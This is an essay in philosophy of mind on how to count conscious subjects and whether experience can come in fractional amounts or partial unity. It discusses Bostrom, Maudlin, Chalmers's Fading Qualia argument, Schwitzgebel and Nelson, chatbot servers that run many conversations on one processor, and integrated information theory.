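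Another possible answer is that a machine with different possibilities undergoes a different physical process. Maudlin rejects this by imagining a pinball table on which the ball always follows the same path. Removing a few pins that the ball never comes near might change where it would have gone after a different push, but the ball still rolls down the table by the same process. He makes a similar point about brains. Suppose that a perfect scanner records the same neurons firing in the same pattern on two occasions, and that a surgeon has cut one unused connection in between. It would be bizarre to suspect that the patient was conscious only the first time.

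Hardcastle's *Conscious Computations* (1993) argues that Maudlin misconceives the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations, and that a computational theory of consciousness remains possible once we draw that distinction properly. Klein's *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem* (2008) responds to Maudlin by accepting that consciousness depends on activity and arguing that computation can too. On Klein's view, a computation consists in changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that carries it out, and so doesn't require extraneous structure.

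A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile now, even if nobody ever drops it, so dispositions seem less remote than events that merely could have happened. Bostrom, referring to earlier work by Klein, points out that the second subject also appears at step 3 on this approach. The upper and lower halves of the wire have no separate dispositions to conduct or block a signal until the sheet goes in, after which each half has a full set of parts with their own dispositions.

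However, step 3 doesn't change the intrinsic properties of the copper in the upper half, only what lies next to it. The copper's ability to respond independently therefore depends on the arrangement of copper and insulation together, so the sheet looks rather like one of Maudlin's idle pieces of metal.

A better defence of Bostrom starts from how we count ordinary things. Whether several parts make up one thing often depends on what would happen if someone disturbed them. Two boards lying side by side on trestles are one tabletop if they are glued together and two boards if they are not, even if nobody pulls on them and nothing moves. Bostrom could say that unused links likewise determine how many machines there are, and that each machine's activity then determines what it experiences. The links would then have a smaller role than the idle machinery in Olympia's case, which had to determine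 whether there was a toothache or no experience at all.

The defence won't satisfy everyone, since glue doesn't normally affect how much pain there is. But the alternative is to count subjects by activity alone, which means either accepting that there are many subjects in every thick wire or giving up Duplication.

### Many conversations on one processor

Bostrom's halves do the same thing with different copper, whereas computers that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use the same hardware to do different things. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, explains that it would be wasteful to reserve expensive processors for individual users. While preparing one reply, a processor will probably work on many customers' requests almost simultaneously. A conversation can also move to another server between replies, and the new server then has to recalculate the whole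 history.

Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, asks what would follow if such a computation would be conscious when run by itself. Drawing on debates about personal identity, he considers whether many minds can be interwoven in a single cluster of processors or whether the cluster can have at most one. He finds both positions coherent and doesn't think it is clear how to decide between them.

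The test from the copper wire favours many minds. In a simplified model, suppose that a processor handles two conversations by multiplying two lists of numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, by the same table of weights, *W*. The results are

*y*₁ = *x*₁*W* and *y*₂ = *x*₂*W*

Changing the first conversation changes *y*₁ but not *y*₂. The two computations are as independent as the halves of the wire after step 3, because each would respond to its own inputs whatever happened to the other. This remains true if the two customers type the same words, so that *x*₁ = *x*₂. By this test there would then be two subjects with identical experiences, although no insulation separates the computations and they share much of their circuitry.

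Someone who wants each subject to have its own physical basis will prefer the other option. In another paper, Shiller discusses a definition that requires the components that carry out the relevant parts of an algorithm to be allocated mainly to one computational system. RANDOM.ORG, a website that generates random numbers from atmospheric noise, illustrates what he means by dedicated equipment, since its service has a single computational function. Processors that divide their time among thousands of customers would presumably not qualify.

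If subjects had to meet such a requirement, their number could depend on how busy the servers were. A conversation that shared its processor with fifty others during the day might have no subject of its own, but it might have one at three in the morning, when nobody else was using the machine, even though the calculations and replies would be the same. This is as hard to accept as Maudlin's rusting chain, because in both cases a subject would appear or disappear without any change in the process supposed to produce it. Allowing many minds on one processor avoids that result, but then a subject's boundaries can follow the flow of information where no physical boundary exists.

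## Fractional amounts of experience

When engineers extend perfect insulation through a computer one component at a time, each part of the experience occurs either once or twice. Bostrom gets a stranger result from his Case 2, in which a sheet of insulation runs through every component from the start but is too thin to block the current. Engineers then thicken the sheet until the two halves are completely separate.

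He models the leaking sheet as a collection of randomizing devices, each of which lets a signal cross with probability *P* at any given time. When *P* = 1, the sheet makes no difference and there is one computer, and when *P* = 0, no signal can cross and there are two.

What happens in between depends on how often the devices randomize. If each device settles at the start of a run and stays that way, some parts of the machine are perfectly insulated and others are not insulated at all, as in Case 1. If the devices randomize constantly and *P* is fairly large, signals usually cross often enough to stop the halves from working independently, so there is one stream of experience.

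But every device might happen to block every signal, even though each was likely to let some through. With ten devices that randomize ten times each at *P* = 1/2, the chance of this is 1/2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. Nothing crossed between the halves during such a run, so one could argue that there were two streams. However, Bostrom suggests that a system may have to be somewhat reliable to carry out a computation at all, in which case a lucky sequence of events only mimics one. Since reliability comes in degrees, the doubling of the experience would too. He asks whether we should then say that there are 1.78 experiences, or that it is indeterminate whether there are one or two.

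These degrees differ from those in Case 1, where a simulated person's experience of red could occur twice and the headache only once. With the leaking sheet, both experiences are partly duplicated, and to the same degree.

### Computers that succeed by luck

The same puzzle arises for a single computer, so rejecting Duplication does not avoid it. An AND gate should output 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Bostrom imagines gates that follow this rule with a probability of 95% and otherwise choose an output at random. A computer made of them would nearly always go wrong in a long calculation, but very occasionally it would pass through exactly the right states. He distinguishes several ways in which this could happen:

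- **Case 2b(i).** Each gate has a reliable core that a chance device can disable, and no gate malfunctions during the run.
- **Case 2b(ii).** Some gates malfunction, but their random outputs happen to be correct.
- **Case 2b(iii).** The gates have no reliable core. Each has only a tendency to give the correct output, and every gate happens to give it.

Bostrom applies Klein's view that running a program depends on the dispositions of a machine's parts. In Case 2b(i), the gates had the right dispositions and operated according to them, so the computer ran the program. In Case 2b(ii), the chance devices had switched off some of those dispositions, so the computer only mimicked the program.

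The verdict on Case 2b(ii) is severe. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 operations, and a malfunctioning gate's output is in effect a fair coin toss. Among runs in which every output is correct, an average of about 26 operations will be coin tosses, and only about one run in 190 billion will have no malfunctions. It is hard to believe that 26 lucky coin tosses among 1,000 operations would prevent a headache. It might be better to treat the faulty gates as gaps in the circuit and ask whether the remaining operations are enough for the headache or part of it.

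That option isn't available in Case 2b(iii), because no gate malfunctions. Bostrom gives this example of an AND gate whose behaviour is inherently probabilistic:

| Inputs | Probability of output 0 | Probability of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0, 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1, 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1, 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

### The argument for fractions

Now imagine a long series of computers. The gates in the first are perfectly reliable, those in each later computer are very slightly less so, and those in the last give outputs that have nothing to do with their inputs. Suppose that each computer, by luck where necessary, completes a run in which every output is correct. All of them have then passed through the same states. Bostrom's argument runs roughly as follows:

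1. The first computer runs the program and produces a complete experience.
2. Computers near the start of the series also run it, since real computers run programs even though their components aren't perfect.
3. The last computer doesn't run the program, because its outputs match only by chance.
4. There is no exact degree of unreliability at which a complete experience would plausibly give way to none.
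5. The computers in the middle don't produce fragments of the experience, because their gates are all equally unreliable and nothing favours one fragment over another.
6. So an experience can occur to a greater or lesser degree without any difference in what it is like.

Bostrom proposes that intermediate cases differ in the quantity of experience they produce. One such computer might produce 0.85 of a stream of experience, with the same colours and the same headache as a complete stream. A partly separated computer could produce between one and two streams, if each pair of components has some chance of responding separately and some chance of pooling its inputs.

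Someone who agrees with Maudlin that experience depends only on what physically happens may reject the third premise. On this view, if the last computer goes through the same activity as the first, it has the same headache, and there are no degrees of experience to explain. But then a row of coins that happened to land in the right order might also be in pain, unless something besides the order of events matters.

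Another objection is that each computer in the series may be fully running its own probabilistic program, rather than all of them running one program more or less well. A machine with the gates in the table, for example, perfectly runs a program in which each gate is supposed to be correct 99% of the time. We would then have to ask which of these programs produce experience. The fourth premise would still make a sharp threshold look implausible, but an unreliable gate would no longer be evidence that a program was only partly running.

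### Less of the same pain

If a pain falls from 1 unit to 0.3 and feels exactly the same, Bostrom says there is less of it in the same sense that there is less pain when one subject has a certain pain than when two do. He considers calling the quantity "intensity" but thinks this could mislead, because an intense pain feels different from a mild one, whereas 0.3 of a severe headache still feels severe.

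The comparison is clear for whole numbers, since taking away one of two sufferers leaves one, but we have no familiar example of three tenths of a sufferer. We can still give the fraction some meaning through its consequences for ethics and evidence, as Bostrom does for Duplication. If quantities add up, ten computers that each have 0.3 of a headache contain as much pain as three that each have a whole one, and we have as much reason to prevent it. Suppose you know that two computers are producing an experience exactly like yours, one with a quantity of 1 and the other with 0.3. If you weight them by quantity, your probability of being on the first should be 1/1.3, or about 77%.

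Paying attention to your headache couldn't improve that estimate. Both computers pass through the same states, so a person running on either would describe the pain in the same words. Similarly, nobody can tell by introspection whether an exact duplicate of them exists in another city.

Alternatively, Bostrom suggests, we could say that it is indeterminate whether a computer in the middle of the series runs the program, and treat fractional numbers as a refinement of our original concept of a mind. The refined concept would let us state definite truths that the old one can't express, and he thinks this could one day matter for ethics. However, if several refinements fit the old concept equally well, the same computer might count as 0.85 of a mind under one and 0.6 under another. How much we ought to do for the person it simulates shouldn't depend on which refinement we adopt. We could use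 the number to decide how to act only if some fact about the computer made one refinement better than the others.

### If reliabilities multiply

Bostrom says that the degree of experience varies smoothly with the reliability of the components, but gives no function from one to the other. A simple candidate is multiplication, because the probability that independent gates are all correct is the product of their separate probabilities. If each of *n* operations is correct with probability *p*, the quantity would be

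*Q* = *p*ⁿ

If 1,000 operations are each correct 99% of the time, they produce 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, of an experience. To produce 0.85 of an experience, each operation would have to be correct about 99.984% of the time.

The multiplication rule would assign brains almost no experience, because whether a synapse passes on a signal is partly a matter of chance. Suppose, for illustration, that a second of experience involves a billion synaptic events and that one in ten million fails. The product is then about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Nobody would notice, because a low quantity of experience does not change its quality. But one perfectly reliable computer simulating one person would contain vastly more experience than the human population, and anyone who weighted observers by quantity would be almost certain of being that simulated person. This is a good reason to reject the rule.

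The rule also factors in unreliability twice. If a million computers each attempt the 1,000 operations, about 43 will get every output right. Under the rule, each of those 43 successes is only 0.00004 of an experience, for a total of about 0.002. The rule also makes the quantity depend on how long we take the experience to be. A run of 100 operations has a quantity of 0.37, so ten separate headaches of that length would contain far more pain than one continuous headache ten times as long.

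A better function shouldn't shrink just because the computation is longer, but it should still reach zero when the gates are random. Averaging the probabilities satisfies only the first condition, because a gate that tosses a fair coin is correct half the time. Averaging 2*p* − 1 instead satisfies both, because 2*p* − 1 is zero for a coin toss. For the gate in the table, it is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, which is how much the correct inputs raise the probability of an output of 1.

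| Rule | 1,000 operations at 0.99 | 1,000,000 operations at 0.99 | 1,000 coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of *p* | 0.00004 | about 10⁻⁴³⁶⁵ | about 10⁻³⁰¹ |
| Average of *p* | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| Average of 2*p* − 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Product, with five gates voting on each operation | 0.99 | 0.00005 | about 10⁻³⁰¹ |

An average has a different defect, which is that it depends on how finely we divide the machine. Suppose a wire carries a bit correctly 99% of the time. If we treat it as ten shorter wires in a row, each must be correct about 99.9% of the time. The average then rises, although the wire hasn't changed. With a fine enough division, any wire that isn't completely random gets a score close to 1. Multiplying the values of 2*p* − 1 avoids this, because the ten short wires together give the same 0.98 as the long one. But multiplying also led to the earlier result that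 brains have almost no experience.

The last row of the table shows how redundancy can help. If five gates carry out each operation and a perfectly reliable device takes the majority answer, the result is wrong only about once in 100,000 operations. A brain might similarly have nearly a whole experience if experience depends on the behaviour of large groups of neurons, since a group can work reliably even when its synapses don't. The calculation must then start from the right groups, and longer computations need more redundancy, as the fall from 0.99 to 0.00005 shows. We would need a theory of which level of organization experience depends on before we could assign any brain a number.

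We could also treat chance as part of the brain's program. A synapse that is supposed to transmit 30% of the signals it receives, and does so, is then working perfectly. This is probably the most natural way to avoid concluding that the brain has only a fractional amount of experience, but it weakens the case for fractional experience in general, because the computers in the middle of Bostrom's series run their own probabilistic programs perfectly too.

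An S-shaped curve might assign nearly 1 to brains and ordinary computers and nearly 0 to random machines. But the steeper the curve is in the middle, the more it resembles the sharp boundary that the argument for fractions was meant to avoid.

### Whether consciousness can be partly present

Many people will feel that no formula can help, because an experience either occurs or doesn't. The philosophers Michael Antony (2008), Philip Goff (2013) and Jonathan Simon (2017) have argued against vagueness about whether consciousness is present. In *Borderline consciousness*, Schwitzgebel (2023) defends the opposing view that there are borderline cases, in which it is neither definitely true nor definitely false that there is something it is like to be a creature or to be in some state.

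He first distinguishes borderline consciousness from vagueness in what someone experiences. You can imagine a speckled hen without imagining an exact number of speckles, but you are definitely imagining something. In borderline consciousness, it would be indefinite whether any experience is occurring.

Schwitzgebel grants that a state between having experience and lacking it seems inconceivable. We can imagine that a garden snail has a dim flow of sensation, or that it has no experience. If we try to imagine something in between, we imagine a very faint experience, which is still an experience. The same happens with the moment between dreamless sleep and waking. According to Schwitzgebel, Goff relies broadly on this kind of inconceivability when he rejects vagueness and embraces panpsychism.

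Schwitzgebel replies that trying to imagine a borderline state is self-defeating, because imagining what a state is like means imagining that there is definitely something it is like, which is false of a borderline state by definition. It is like refusing to believe in a borderline shade of green until someone finds a definite green that matches it. He also compares the objector to a student who can't picture 3*i* sheep and concludes that imaginary numbers make no sense. Nobody can picture 3*i* sheep, but the mathematics contains no contradiction.

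The reply removes one reason for thinking that borderline cases are impossible, but it doesn't show that there are any. Schwitzgebel recognizes that the objection could return if something about the nature of consciousness required that we be able to imagine all its cases from the inside. Our failure to imagine borderline cases would then count against them. Opponents therefore need an argument for that requirement. The requirement has some initial appeal, because we know about consciousness by having it, whereas we don't have to be bald to know about baldness.

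Schwitzgebel supports his view by arguing that almost every naturalistic theory bases consciousness on something that comes in degrees. On global workspace theories, for example, information is conscious when it is available to many systems across the brain, and no exact degree of availability stands out as the boundary. He also considers two ways to defend a sharp boundary.

Consciousness can be compared to ice, which has many properties that liquid water lacks. If consciousness appeared as a large, sudden change, we should expect memory, attention and behaviour to change abruptly with it. Sudden changes do occur in the brain, but falling asleep, going under anaesthetic and growing from an embryo into a child don't always involve such an abrupt change. If consciousness switched on while everything else changed slowly, it would have little to do with the brain processes that were supposed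 to explain it, or with anything we do.

The other defence compares consciousness to money. Having one penny is definitely different from having none, though the difference hardly matters in practice. On this view, the simplest conscious creature has a minimal experience, such as one grey dot. Schwitzgebel asks which animal that could be. Lizards, ants and snails all have fairly complex senses, so if they are conscious, they presumably experience more than a dot. The search for a creature with so little experience leads to extremely simple systems, which brings the view close to panpsychism.

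Bostrom's notion of quantity allows for a kind of small amount of experience that Schwitzgebel doesn't consider in his penny analogy. An experience could be rich in detail but tiny in quantity, so a lizard might see its whole surroundings with a quantity of 0.001. Bostrom says his proposal is compatible with epistemicism about vagueness. Every system might either have experience or lack it, and those that have it might have different amounts, just as sticks have different lengths.

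For this reason, the claim that experience is either present or absent does not by itself refute fractional quantities. Schwitzgebel and Nelson doubt that existing arguments against indeterminate consciousness also apply to a definite fraction. They report that philosophers they talk to are nonetheless more sceptical of fractions than of indeterminacy. This is understandable, since a fraction requires us to accept both an unfamiliar quantity and an exact value for it.

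### The Fading Qualia argument

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers argues that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have exactly similar qualia, whatever they are made of. He uses "functional organization" to mean the pattern of causal relations among a system's parts, inputs and outputs. He assumes the opposite of his conclusion and tries to show that this has implausible consequences.

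Suppose a robot has the same functional organization as Chalmers but no experience, because its brain is made of silicon. Chalmers is at a noisy basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms, and perhaps has a headache. We can construct a series of cases in which silicon chips replace more and more of his neurons, each chip doing exactly what the neuron it replaces did. The last case is a copy of the robot. His behaviour is the same in every case, but his experience must be gone by the last one.

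Experience might vanish suddenly when one chip replaces one neuron. We could then switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping the two back and forth. Chalmers finds this almost incredible, because the switch would happen at an arbitrary point and would require a brute discontinuity that no known fundamental law contains.

The alternative is that his experience fades. Joe, who is halfway through the series, would then see pale pink instead of red, hear a distant rumble instead of shouting, and feel a twinge instead of a throbbing headache. But Joe functions just as Chalmers does, so he praises the vivid uniforms and complains about the noise. He would be rational and attentive, yet wrong about everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks it much more likely that Joe's qualia haven't faded. If they never fade and never vanish suddenly, the robot is conscious.

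John Searle describes a version in which Joe notices the change. He realizes that he is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice report a red object. Chalmers answers that Joe's brain could not produce this new belief or the accompanying horror, because the remaining neurons work as they always did and the chips do what the neurons they replaced did.

Some people really are wrong about their experience in this way, such as blind patients who insist that they can see. Chalmers sets them aside because their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's is not. Ned Block objects that Joe's introspection is failing completely, so Joe could also count as impaired. Ruling this out because Joe's functional organization is normal would assume that functional organization is all that matters. This is a fair complaint about how Chalmers defines impairment, although Joe's situation is bizarre whether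 or not we call him impaired.

### Fading in quantity alone

Bostrom points out that Joe could describe his experience correctly throughout. The red could stay bright and the headache could keep throbbing while the quantity of both fell from 1 towards 0. Joe would miss only this change in quantity, which introspection couldn't reveal. If so, the argument doesn't rule out that silicon produces no experience. Bostrom adds that this undermines one argument for Chalmers's principle but doesn't show that the principle is false.

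Chalmers had partly anticipated such a reply. He says that if all the distinctions in someone's experience remained until they vanished together, that would just be another sudden disappearance. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, makes a similar objection to Bostrom. If reducing the quantity of experience always preserves its quality, the robot at the end is conscious, but if the quality is preserved only until the last step, a vivid experience disappears at that step.

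A defender of fading quantity can answer that very little disappears when the last neuron is replaced. If the brain has 100 billion neurons and each contributes equally to the quantity, replacing the last one removes one 100-billionth of an experience, the same amount as every earlier replacement. Chalmers objected to sudden disappearance because it would make one magnitude depend discontinuously on another, but here the quantity falls smoothly to zero. The answer works only if we already accept that a detailed experience can exist in such a tiny amount, so people who find that unintelligible will side with Mogensen.

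It is also unclear why the quantity of Joe's experience should fall. In Case 2b(iii), the quantity falls because the components become less reliable, but the chips in Joe's head are as reliable as the neurons they replaced. On the computational view that Bostrom assumes elsewhere, a complete silicon copy would have a complete experience. Someone who thinks Joe's experience is fading needs a separate reason to believe that silicon contributes less than living tissue. The unreliable computers show only that the quantity could fall without any change in quality.

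### Resisting the argument through vagueness

Mogensen gives a different answer that requires no fractional quantities. Suppose that an experience just is a certain pattern of activity across a whole brain, as water is a liquid made of H₂O. When chips have replaced enough of the neurons, it becomes unclear whether Joe's head still contains a brain, and so whether the pattern counts as *brain* activity. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience. But he definitely isn't having a duller one instead, because a duller experience would be a different pattern, and the overall pattern hasn't changed.

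Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the metal with gold. At some stage it is indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but there is definitely no bronze of anyone else.

This avoids both options in Chalmers's argument. Joe is not someone who is definitely conscious and badly mistaken about it. And on theories that leave borderline statements neither true nor false, it is not true of any two neighbouring cases that the experience occurs in one and not in the next.

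Mogensen allows that statements can be true to a degree, depending on how many of the acceptable precise definitions of "brain" would make them true. "Joe has the experience" could then become gradually less true as the chips accumulate. But a degree of truth of 0.85 is different from 0.85 of an experience. In the working paper of the same title (2024), Mogensen notes that "Someone is in pain" presumably isn't truer when two people are in pain than when one is. If Joe has 0.85 of a pain, there is definitely some pain to relieve, whereas if "Joe is in pain" is true only to degree 0.85, there is none on some acceptable ways of drawing the boundary.

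This assumes that consciousness can have borderline cases, which Chalmers and many others find counterintuitive. Mogensen lists a 2021 book by Michael Tye among works on their side. *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021) records that Tye had once defended the opposite view. Mogensen replies that anyone who identifies experience with brain activity has a reason to expect borderline cases, because what counts as brain activity is obviously vague.

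Epistemicists, who think every vague word has a hidden exact boundary, must hold that replacing one particular neuron ends the experience. Mogensen uses an analogy to make this less shocking. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time, the pencil marks fade, but the sentence still describes the socks as bright yellow for as long as it is on the page. Similarly, whatever carries the content of Joe's experience could deteriorate until nothing was left of it, without the uniforms ever looking duller to him.

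The approach is hardest to defend if surgeons replace all the neurons that handle vision before any others. Joe might then become blind but keep his hearing and his headache, in which case he would be badly wrong about his own experience. To rule this out, Mogensen assumes that no part of the pattern is conscious except as a part of the whole. Joe therefore has the complete experience, including the colours, if the whole still counts as brain activity, and no experience at all if it doesn't.

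This assumption is controversial. According to Victor Lamme's theory, for example, local activity at the back of the brain can produce visual experience without any such brain-wide pattern. But Mogensen points out that Lamme's theory also weakens Chalmers's argument. If local activity is enough for experience, a person could have an experience that never reached the areas at the front of the brain involved in introspection. It would then be less surprising if someone like Joe were wrong about what he was experiencing.

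A similar treatment might work for Bostrom's unreliable computers. In the middle of the series, it could be indeterminate whether a computer runs the program for a severe headache, but definite that it doesn't run one for a milder headache. We would then not need a formula for converting reliability into an amount of pain. But we would have to accept that there may be no answer to whether the simulated person is in pain, even though any pain they had would be severe.

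## Between one subject and two

The two halves of Bostrom's split computer carry the same signals, but the halves of a brain, and of most machines anyone would build, do different things and pass information to each other through the links between them. Cutting those links one at a time changes the information each half can get about the other. Roelofs describes the reverse process, in which surgeons join two conscious brains one neural connection at a time until there is plainly one subject. Duplication and Unification don't settle these cases, because the two sides never match.

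### The case against a jump

Schwitzgebel and Nelson apply their four options to this series: the same number of subjects throughout, no subjects at any stage, a jump, or a gradual change.

They report that Roelofs thinks the number of subjects stays the same, because every collection of concrete things is a conscious subject. Three particles would form seven subjects: each particle, each pair, and all three together. In general, *n* particles would form 2ⁿ − 1 subjects. Surgery rearranges the particles in two brains without changing how many collections they form, so it neither creates nor destroys a subject. But Roelofs also recognizes *intelligent* subjects, and thinks there is no exact moment when two of these become one. What changes gradually is which collections are intelligent, so asking how many subjects can think about their own headaches raises the original question again.

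The main argument against a jump is that a single connection barely alters how the joined brains are built or how they work, while the difference between one subject and two seems enormous. Schwitzgebel and Nelson also point out that anyone who believes in jumps must claim that no possible way of joining any two subjects passes through even one unclear moment, while their own view needs only one case that does.

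In an earlier article, Schwitzgebel and Nelson discuss two ways to defend a sharp boundary, using the example of a computer in orbit that communicates with 200 robots on a planet. If the links are sparse, there are 201 minds, and if they are fast and dense enough, there is one. One defense is the Phase Transition View, on which adding links eventually tips the whole system into a new way of working, much as a slight nudge tips a basketball on the rim into the hoop. Perception, memory and action would all change together, so the change in the number of minds would come with a large change in function. This could happen in some systems, but there is no reason to expect it in every possible design, or at exactly the point where 201 minds become one.

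The other defence, Discrete Phenomenal Realism, holds that facts about experience are sharp even when function changes smoothly. One more bit of connectivity could then turn 201 subjects into one without changing any robot's behaviour. Schwitzgebel and Nelson test this view with a case in which the 200 robots do most of their thinking in a shared box. The box gives each robot the same 999,999 experiences, and each robot's own processor adds one more, such as a barely noticeable circle at the edge of its vision. A switch turns these private experiences off. If the robots then become a single subject, a prankster can remove 199 subjects and bring them back by flicking a switch that changes almost nothing anyone experiences. If there are still 200 subjects, they all have exactly the same experiences, produced by the same processors.

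Defenders of Duplication already accept that distinct subjects can be exactly alike, but they can distinguish them by their separate machines. Here the remaining difference is that the box is connected to 200 bodies, which seems a poor reason for the same processing to produce 200 headaches.

### Two kinds of partial unity

Schwitzgebel and Nelson allow for two kinds of case between one subject and two, and do not choose between them.

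In one kind of case, every experience definitely occurs, but the relation between some of them is partial or indeterminate. Marcel feels the warmth of the tea and tastes the cake, but has these experiences neither fully together nor fully apart. On Bayne and Chalmers's account of unity, this would mean that a larger experience only partly, or only indeterminately, contains both. On Dainton's account, it would mean that co-consciousness comes in degrees or has vague cases.

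In the other kind, unity is definite but not transitive. The warmth is unified with the taste, and the taste with a memory of Combray, but the warmth is not unified with the memory. The shared-parts account of drifting runs has the same structure, although the sharing there depends on Unification, while here it depends on tissue or circuits that two systems share.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson illustrate this with two cases in which two aliens' brains overlap. In Tiny Overlap, each alien has a million experiences of its own, and they share only the faint sound of a distant motor. In Massive Overlap, they share a million experiences and differ only in that one sees a green dot on the left of its visual field and the other sees a red dot on the right. If the two brains slowly fuse, the first case turns into the second. The middle row of this table gives another example.

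| Case | Private experiences on each side | Shared experiences | Total | Natural description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Overlap | 1,000,000 | 1 | 2,000,001 | Two subjects who share one experience |
| Halfway | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1,500,000 | Neither definitely one nor definitely two |
| Massive Overlap | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,002 | One very slightly disunified subject |

If a subject is a largest possible set of experiences that are all unified with one another, there are two subjects in every row. The number would fall to one only when one of the two dots disappeared. Schwitzgebel and Nelson don't think such slight disunity should be enough for a second subject. They suggest that a subject may need only *sufficient* unity. There may then be no single best way to divide experiences into subjects.

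A single number can also describe an intermediate case poorly. The computer and its 200 robots might be somewhere between one subject and 201, but calling them 101 subjects would suggest 101 ordinary people. Some robots might also be more closely connected to the computer than others, in which case listing each robot's degree of connection would describe the system better than any total.

In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel explains how a machine's experiences could be only partly unified. In the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's version of global workspace theory, a single workspace makes information available to the rest of the brain all at once, so human experience would usually be unified and definite. A robot might instead broadcast information about walking to one area and information about speech to another, with only a few connections between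 them. If consciousness is availability to the rest of the system, experiences available to different but overlapping parts of the system would be unified with some of their neighbours and not with others.

### Trying to imagine a partly unified experience

Many people will object that partial unity is inconceivable. If you try to imagine warmth and taste that are only partly unified, you will probably imagine the warmth clearly and the taste faintly in the background. But a faint taste that you experience along with the warmth is fully unified with it. If you remove the connection entirely, you imagine two separate experiences, and there seems to be nothing between full unity and separation.

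Schwitzgebel and Nelson reply, as they do about borderline consciousness, that the objector is asking for something contradictory. Imagining two experiences side by side unifies them in a single act of imagination, but the experiences in question are by definition not fully unified. Nobody can imagine having Marcel's taste of cake together with the piano sonata that Odette is hearing elsewhere, but we don't infer from this that Marcel and Odette can't both exist. A creature with neurons in its tentacles might remember a partly unified experience perfectly well, through memories that were themselves only partly unified.

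The comparison with Marcel and Odette fits intransitive unity better than partial unity. We can imagine his experience and then hers, just as we can imagine warmth with taste and then taste with memory. We only fail to imagine the whole arrangement at once. But partial unity between two experiences has no smaller, fully unified pieces to imagine in turn. Our failure to imagine it is still weak evidence against it, because we would fail even if it were possible, but we understand less clearly what is supposed to be possible than in the intransitive case.

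A different objection concerns vagueness. According to Schwitzgebel and Nelson, these three claims can't all be true:

1. Reality contains no vagueness at its most basic level.
2. The unity of experiences belongs to that basic level.
3. It is sometimes vague whether two experiences are unified.

Philosophers have argued for each of the first two, and Roelofs is among those who defend the second. Together they rule out the third. Schwitzgebel and Nelson say that Daniel Dennett, whose work inspired their article, would have rejected the second. He thought of consciousness as something like fame in the brain, and a process can be famous among some of its neighbours and unknown to others. People who think that consciousness consists in the way a system processes information can also reject the second, since whether two parts of a system share information depends on many smaller facts. Rejecting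 it is harder for someone like Dainton, who holds that nothing further explains co-consciousness.

The three claims are a problem only for indeterminate unity. If unity were a fundamental quantity like electric charge, it could come in degrees without being vague, and two experiences could be unified to degree exactly 0.4. Intransitive unity also avoids the problem, because any two experiences definitely are or definitely aren't unified. However, intransitive unity brings back sharp boundaries on a smaller scale. If each of two brains produces a million experiences, there are 10¹² pairs with one experience from each brain. As surgeons join the brains, each pair that becomes unified must do so at one particular connection. It is easier to believe that one connection unites a faint hum with a green dot than that it removes a whole subject, but it is just as hard to explain why the boundary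 falls where it does.

### Integrated information theory

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) is probably the strongest basis for a sharp boundary, because a general rule determines where the boundary falls. The theory identifies the physical basis of consciousness with a set of units, such as neurons, whose effects on one another are as irreducible as possible.

To measure this, one considers every way of cutting the set into parts. *System Integrated Information* (2022) describes cuts that remove a part's inputs from the rest of the set, its outputs to the rest, or both. For each cut, one calculates how much less the whole set determines about its own previous and next states after the cut. The cut that makes the least difference, after adjusting for the number of connections it could affect, gives the system's integrated information, written φₛ. If some cut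 makes no difference, the set is two or more separate systems and its φₛ is zero.

Many overlapping sets can have a positive φₛ. Your whole brain overlaps with its left half, for example, and both may be integrated. The theory's exclusion postulate allows only one of them to be conscious. *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* (2026) states the rule precisely. A set *S* is a complex, the kind of system that can have an experience, if

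φₛ(*S*) > φₛ(*S*′)

for every other set *S*′ that overlaps with it. *Non-Separability of Physical Systems as a Foundation of Consciousness* gives a simple illustration with five units, numbered 3 to 7. One compares the integration of all five with that of {3, 4, 5} and that of {6, 7}. If the five together have the highest value, there is one complex, and otherwise there are two smaller ones.

*System Integrated Information* calculates φₛ for a system of this kind. Four units form two pairs, with connections of strength 0.4 within each pair and 0.15 between the pairs. The weakest place to cut the system is between the pairs, and φₛ for all four units is 0.1477. Under the theory, the system would contain two complexes if each pair on its own had a φₛ above 0.1477, and one if every smaller set of units had a lower value.

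*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) applies the whole procedure to several small networks. Six units connected in a one-way ring form a single complex with a φₛ of 1.74, while a network built from modules splits into three complexes along its weak points. The most relevant example is a lattice of densely connected units, which initially forms a single complex. After a slight modification, four of the units have a higher φₛ than the whole lattice. Those four then form a complex and the whole lattice is no longer one, although its φₛ is still above zero.

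The same thing can turn one subject into two. Suppose that each half of a brain has a φₛ of 0.3 whatever happens to the links between them, and that no other set does better. As a surgeon cuts the links, the value for the whole falls:

| φₛ of the whole | φₛ of each half | Complexes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3001 | 0.3000 | 1 |
| 0.2999 | 0.3000 | 2 |

(If all three values were exactly 0.3, the rule as stated would count none of them, so it needs a further provision for ties.)

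Schwitzgebel and Nelson acknowledge that IIT is an exception to their claim that nearly every naturalistic theory allows for unclear cases, because it always gives a whole number of subjects. They object that tiny structural differences can then change the number of subjects by an arbitrarily large amount. If the orbiting computer and each robot had a φₛ of 0.3, a small fall in the whole network's φₛ would turn one subject into 201. Reversing the change would replace all 201 subjects with one, even though each robot's own circuits were as integrated as before.

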